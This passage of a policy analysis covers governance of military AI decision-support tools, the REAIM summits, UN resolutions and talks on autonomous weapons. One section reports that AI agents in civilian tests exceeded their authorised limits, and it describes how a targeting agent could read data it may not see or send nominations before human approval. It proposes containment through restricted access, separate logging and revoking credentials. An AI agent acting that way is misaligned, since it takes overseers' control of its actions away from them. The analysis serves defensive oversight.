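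A stop switch can prevent a weapon's next attack, but in a decision-support tool it stops only new recommendations and leaves the old ones in circulation. Suppose the nomination tool's accuracy falls to 80 per cent one morning and the engineers notice after three hours. At 2,000 nominations in a ten-hour day, the tool has already produced 600, of which about 120 are wrong. Some may be in other databases or in orders to crews. Staff would have to trace and withdraw each one, so the safeguard depends on the audit trails in paragraph 18. A forecast is even harder to withdraw once the brigade has moved to the river and the enemy has responded.

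Someone also has to notice the fault, which is harder when the software doesn't crash. A tool that has begun to confuse water tankers with fuel trucks will still produce high confidence scores. A headquarters could check a random sample of the tool's nominations against independent evidence every hour, and suspend the tool if errors exceeded an agreed number. The commander whose operation would slow down should not make that decision alone.

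The greatest obstacle to shutting down the software may be having no other way to do the work. In exercises before 2026, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues. If a force reduces its staff accordingly, shutting down the software leaves it with about one per cent of the people it once needed. The commander can still shut it down, but she would have to accept far fewer strikes, and perhaps less protection for her own troops, until the engineers finished. The Pentagon kept using Claude after it had decided to drop the model, which shows how strong this pressure can be. A force that wants to be able to shut the software down needs to keep some analysts in practice without it and rehearse the slower procedure.

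### Software that exceeds its authority

Three passages in the Pathways to Action concern software that behaves in ways nobody intended. Paragraph 1 lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI, alongside miscalculation, bias and escalation, but does not define it. Under paragraph 14, governments should recognise the need to consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours", which is a weak request. Paragraph 11 contains a warning about artificial general intelligence. None of them includes a measure for containing a system that exceeds its authority.

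Software doesn't have to be generally intelligent to act outside its authorised limits. In 2026, AI agents did so in civilian tests. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries out the steps itself, for example by running commands or using other software. Given a goal and enough access, it may find a way to reach the goal that its developers never meant to allow.

How much this applies to military analytics depends on what the software can access. If a headquarters adds an agent to its nomination tool and lets it search classified databases, redirect drones and message other units, the agent could gather data it has no permission to see or send a nomination to a crew before the analyst has approved it. According to Newsmax, Maven already lets users ask questions in ordinary language, weighs the available weapons and presents commanders with options. Neither Newsmax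 nor Manson reports that Claude exceeded its authority in Maven. But one added permission could be enough to let such a system carry out the options it presents.

The civilian tests are an imperfect guide to military use. Military networks are often cut off from the internet, which blocks some of the ways things can go wrong but also means that fewer outsiders would notice if something did. A well-run force also checks who may issue an order. A test of one agent with one set of tools does not produce a failure rate that a ministry could apply to another agent, but it gives the ministry's risk assessors a specific failure to look for under paragraph 14 and a reason to test the agent with the permissions it will have in use.

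Human approval protects less against an agent's actions than against a bad nomination, because an agent may take hundreds of steps between human checks. Limiting its access beforehand is more reliable. The headquarters could let the agent read only the databases its task requires, give it no credentials for drones or launchers, and have a separate system record what it does. Deactivating an agent should include cancelling its credentials and stopping any other programs it has started, since closing the window on the analyst's screen may do neither.

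## Which states back the principles, and should they be binding?

About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, and roughly 30 others sent a government representative but did not endorse it, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. At the A Coruña summit, which 85 states attended, endorsers were at first a minority. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn counted 35 the week after the summit. The number had risen to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS, and the undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 names.

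| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Support fell by about two-fifths between the Seoul and A Coruña summits according to the first counts, but by about a quarter according to the latest ones. A few more late signatures would reduce the drop further.

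Spain's list is also mostly European, with 31 of the 45 endorsers in Europe if one counts Armenia, Georgia and Türkiye. Only four (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) are African. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are absent. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states that endorsed the text.

### Why did support fall?

Horowitz and Kahn see the fall as part of a wider split, especially between the United States and Europe. They argue that governments unsure of their future standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Harjani and Liu of RSIS point to the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies as sources of the tension. They also think the summit lost momentum because it was postponed.

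The list of endorsers only partly supports this explanation. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 endorsed the Pathways to Action without the United States. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not, and they may have been wary of annoying Washington because all four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both endorsed it.

American policy could explain why the United States itself stayed out, but its public objections are mainly to a UN role in governing AI, and REAIM is not a UN process. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States has become less supportive of REAIM but has not rejected it the way it rejects UN governance of AI.

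Some observers say the discussions on military AI that began at the UN General Assembly in 2024 drew support away from REAIM. Harjani and Liu call this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which launched REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions. That shows the sponsors saw no rivalry, but other governments may have seen one. A foreign ministry with few disarmament diplomats could reasonably prefer the forum in which every state has a vote. Two months before A Coruña, 167 states voted for the second UN resolution, so at least 122 of them have not endorsed the Pathways to Action. But voting for three days of talks is easier than endorsing 21 recommendations, so the difference doesn't prove that the UN drew support away.

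Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand did not endorse the Pathways to Action, yet all three later proposed formal negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a state's absence from Spain's list of endorsers does not always mean it wants fewer limits. They may have found the summit text too weak or had unrelated reasons. Most governments have not explained their choice, and several of these causes probably contributed.

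### What the United States, Russia and China want

The United States supported the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the second in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats said they feared the resolution would be a first step towards centralised control over AI and American soldiers, and called deciding AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". They welcomed discussion with other countries outside the UN.

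The resolution only arranged talks, so the objection was to where they might lead. That worry has some basis, since many states want binding rules. But the American government has also suspended work on its own alternative, the Political Declaration of 2023, according to Just Security.

The United States also presents military AI as a way to protect people. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), its diplomats said AI would reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of the situation, and called the country the "global gold standard" for responsible military use of AI. That description is generous, given the unfinished tasks and unfilled posts that auditors found at the Pentagon.

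Russia opposed both UN resolutions. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated transcript, records its delegate's reasons. He said the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach, with criteria such as "human centered" and "trustworthy" that are not in humanitarian law. He thought they exaggerated the risks, because AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation. He also objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to including non-governmental organisations, academia and industry.

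The Russian delegate's point about vocabulary is partly right. Human Rights Watch also finds the language of "responsibility" imprecise, but it wants governments to state their legal duties more clearly, whereas the delegate rejected one whole body of those duties. Russia's complaint about REAIM's membership is also partly valid. The hosts excluded Russia because it had invaded Ukraine, so the summits do not represent all states, whether or not the exclusion was justified.

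At the UN's first exchanges on military AI, in June 2026, Russia said it did not oppose a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member and makes recommendations by consensus. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous, since American objections to an agenda item on emerging technologies had already kept the commission from meeting formally that year. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that another UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but that the text explicitly excludes military uses.

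China voted for the 2025 resolution, attended the June exchanges and supported a new UN process on military AI. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for restrictions and close cooperation on AI safety, CNews reports. He said opposing them would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly.

China supports UN talks but refused to endorse the last two REAIM texts. It may prefer the UN because REAIM began as a project of American allies. The UN talks may also be easy to support because they place no limits on China's forces yet. An article in Just Security predicts that China will be cautious about any rule that would quickly limit its military advantages, even though it publicly supports a treaty on autonomous weapons.

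### Going on without the great powers

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in Seoul that "we will never have the whole world on board". Horowitz and Kahn argue that because middle powers created REAIM, they should keep inviting the United States and China without making progress depend on them. They also suggest that the summits could take over the capacity-building help that the Political Declaration used to provide, and give armed forces a place to compare how they use AI safely. They think it would be a mistake to wait for Washington's policy to settle, because armed forces are already adopting the technology with patchy rules or none.

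The weakness is that the states with the most advanced military AI would remain outside. But the middle powers, as customers, can influence American companies. If France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all required suppliers to provide test results and complete logs, an American firm would have a commercial reason to offer a product with both. It could still sell the Pentagon a version without them.

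Kenya announced during the June exchanges that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. This was still the plan when states debated military AI at the UN in October, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Harjani and Liu had argued in February that another summit should focus on putting guardrails into practice instead of writing a fourth outcome document. Just Security suggests that Nairobi could give governments of the global South better access to the companies that develop the technology. Such access may be more useful than another set of principles to a ministry that expects to import its targeting software.

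The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is setting up venues for discussion that do not depend on a summit host. On 17 June 2026 it opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva for research, dialogue and training. In October it announced a forum on AI in international peace and security, which ABC News described as a response to dire concerns about the technology's threat to humanity. Companies and researchers can join these more easily than formal negotiations. But neither the centre nor the forum can adopt rules for states, and UNIDIR's parallel framework for industry is voluntary.

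### The UN resolutions on military AI

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. In it, states affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, according to the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). The First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia cast the two votes against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution led to the secretary-general's 2025 report on states' views, which was to focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, and so put decision support on the UN's agenda.

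For the second resolution, 80/58, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed three days of informal talks. The Dutch delegate called this a step-by-step approach with no fixed endpoint, since some states were ready to move quickly and others were still working out national policies. The First Committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

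Belarus and Iran, which abstained, also raised objections. Belarus said the text lacked clear definitions and failed to distinguish between kinds of weapons. That is a fair criticism, since a rule for target nomination may be useless for logistics. Iran's delegate considered it premature to claim that humanitarian law fully applies to AI. This position is harder to defend, because the people who plan and carry out an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants whatever tools they use.

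At the talks in June 2026, which the United States did not attend, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security. Many favoured an open-ended working group, a temporary body that any UN member may join. Several wanted it to focus on specific subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Resolution 80/58 required the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to provide the First Committee that autumn with a written factual summary of the talks. The summary can inform later negotiations, but it does not commit any government to the views it contains.

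The timing made it difficult for states to decide in autumn 2026 whether to create a working group. The First Committee met in October, a month before the conference that would decide the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons. A new group might overlap with those talks, but waiting would lose momentum. PressAfrik's report on the October debate describes the positions but mentions no vote on such a group. The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control. Pakistan's delegate pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets, while the American delegation repeated that the UN was the wrong place for the subject. If states chose to wait, the committee's next regular session is in autumn 2027, after the Nairobi summit.

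### The talks on autonomous weapons

The committee did vote on autonomous weapons that October. 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Stop Killer Robots reported that 156 had supported a resolution on the subject a year earlier. The two texts differed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that seven governments changed their minds about a treaty.

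The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In early September 2026 their expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it should be binding. The elements included a description of lethal autonomous weapons, and Geo News called this description a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

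The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and that diplomats spent hours on a few words.

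Some delegations refused to have "negotiate", one of the disputed words, in the mandate. The conference settled on a term that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and the Los Angeles Times as "elaborate". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open, but any of the 128 parties can block a protocol in 2028.

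### Why a treaty on autonomous weapons may miss decision support

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the September description covers systems that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Software that suggests a truck as a target to an analyst probably falls outside that description because she intervenes by pressing "approve", even if she has 72 seconds and sees only a label and a score.

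A treaty based on this description would cover a headquarters that sends target nominations to the drones whenever the analyst fails to answer in time. It would also cover drones that look for the class of trucks a commander approved at dusk, but it would not cover an approval that was merely hurried.

A strict treaty limited to autonomous weapons could encourage token human approval. A government that wanted to avoid its restrictions could add an operator and an approval button to a prohibited system without giving the operator enough evidence to refuse. The experts could reduce this risk by defining what counts as human intervention. For example, an approval might count only if the person had information from outside the system and could cancel the attack. Even then, the treaty would not cover analytics such as a forecast used to decide where to send a brigade.

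### The arguments over binding rules

Humanitarian law already binds states when software helps to choose a target. The dispute is over whether they should accept additional duties, such as testing software for each use or giving every reviewer independent evidence.

A treaty would be hard to verify. Copies of a program are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, and a headquarters can change the program's settings as soon as they leave. It could show them a system that drops target nominations nobody has answered, then let such nominations go ahead in wartime. Supporters of a treaty can reply that soldiers follow many rules of war that no foreign inspector checks. Armed forces teach those rules, lawyers advise on them and courts punish some violations. A treaty could also require records such as legal reviews, logs and reports of serious errors. Voluntary principles are just as hard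 to verify, and a state that ignores them breaks no binding commitment. The difficulty of verification is therefore hardly a reason to prefer them to a treaty, though it is a reason to expect less from one.

Voluntary texts have a clearer advantage in speed. The REAIM summits produced three in three years, while the physicist Max Tegmark complained that negotiators in Geneva had just agreed to discuss autonomous weapons "for the 14th year". Horowitz and Kahn warn that UN negotiations may become disconnected from what armed forces actually use. Developers may replace every model a treaty's drafters had in mind before it enters into force, but a treaty doesn't have to name models. A duty to show the reviewer evidence from outside the software would make as much sense for a program written in 2035 as for one in use today. And a ministry that quickly endorses the Pathways to Action may still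 spend years considering its recommendations.

Another argument for voluntary principles is that more states will take part. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who leads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, said in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" could lead many countries to stay away. A voluntary text can keep reluctant states talking, and officials who grow used to a practice may later accept it as a duty. The A Coruña summit weakens this argument, because the United States and China did not endorse its text even though it was non-binding and written largely as invitations. Not all of REAIM's supporters want firmer language either. Britain and France endorsed the Pathways to Action, but both had voted against a UN resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

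Those who want the great powers in a new UN process could offer them a consensus rule. Just Security suggests this might make the United States and Russia more willing to join, since each could block any result it disliked. The November conference showed the drawback of giving states that power. A majority vote in the General Assembly could start treaty negotiations without them, but the resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined. It could also complicate alliances. For example, a Dutch officer in a coalition headquarters might receive target nominations from an American system that offered no independent evidence. Under a treaty that required such evidence, she would have to refuse the nominations or obtain the evidence herself. That would protect civilians in the strikes she handles, though the coalition might give the work to someone else.

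The last argument is that a government that obeys a restriction may lose time, and perhaps soldiers, to an enemy that does not. The American and Russian delegations add that AI can reduce mistakes. Even if both claims are true, they wouldn't justify every shortcut. If a glance at an independent source takes two minutes, checking 2,000 nominations a day takes about 67 hours, or the work of seven more reviewers on ten-hour shifts. An army that can afford the software can probably afford them. Checking takes much longer when a drone has to collect the evidence first. That delay would be most harmful to a force under attack, so a binding rule would have to exempt missile defence. For a planned strike on a warehouse, waiting for the drone is reasonable, because a mistaken strike wastes a munition as well as killing civilians.

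The arguments for binding rules are strongest for software that contributes to attacks, because the duties can be few and general, and the people harmed by a mistake had no say in whether the armed force followed voluntary guidance. Forecasts and planning tools are too varied for one rule, and governments know less about what good control of them looks like, so voluntary exchanges are a better fit for now.

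No current negotiation is due to produce such a rule for decision support, and in the talks on autonomous weapons, states will not decide before 2028 what legal form any agreement should take. National parliaments could act sooner by requiring independent evidence before their own forces approve a nomination, and by applying the same rule to lists received from allies.
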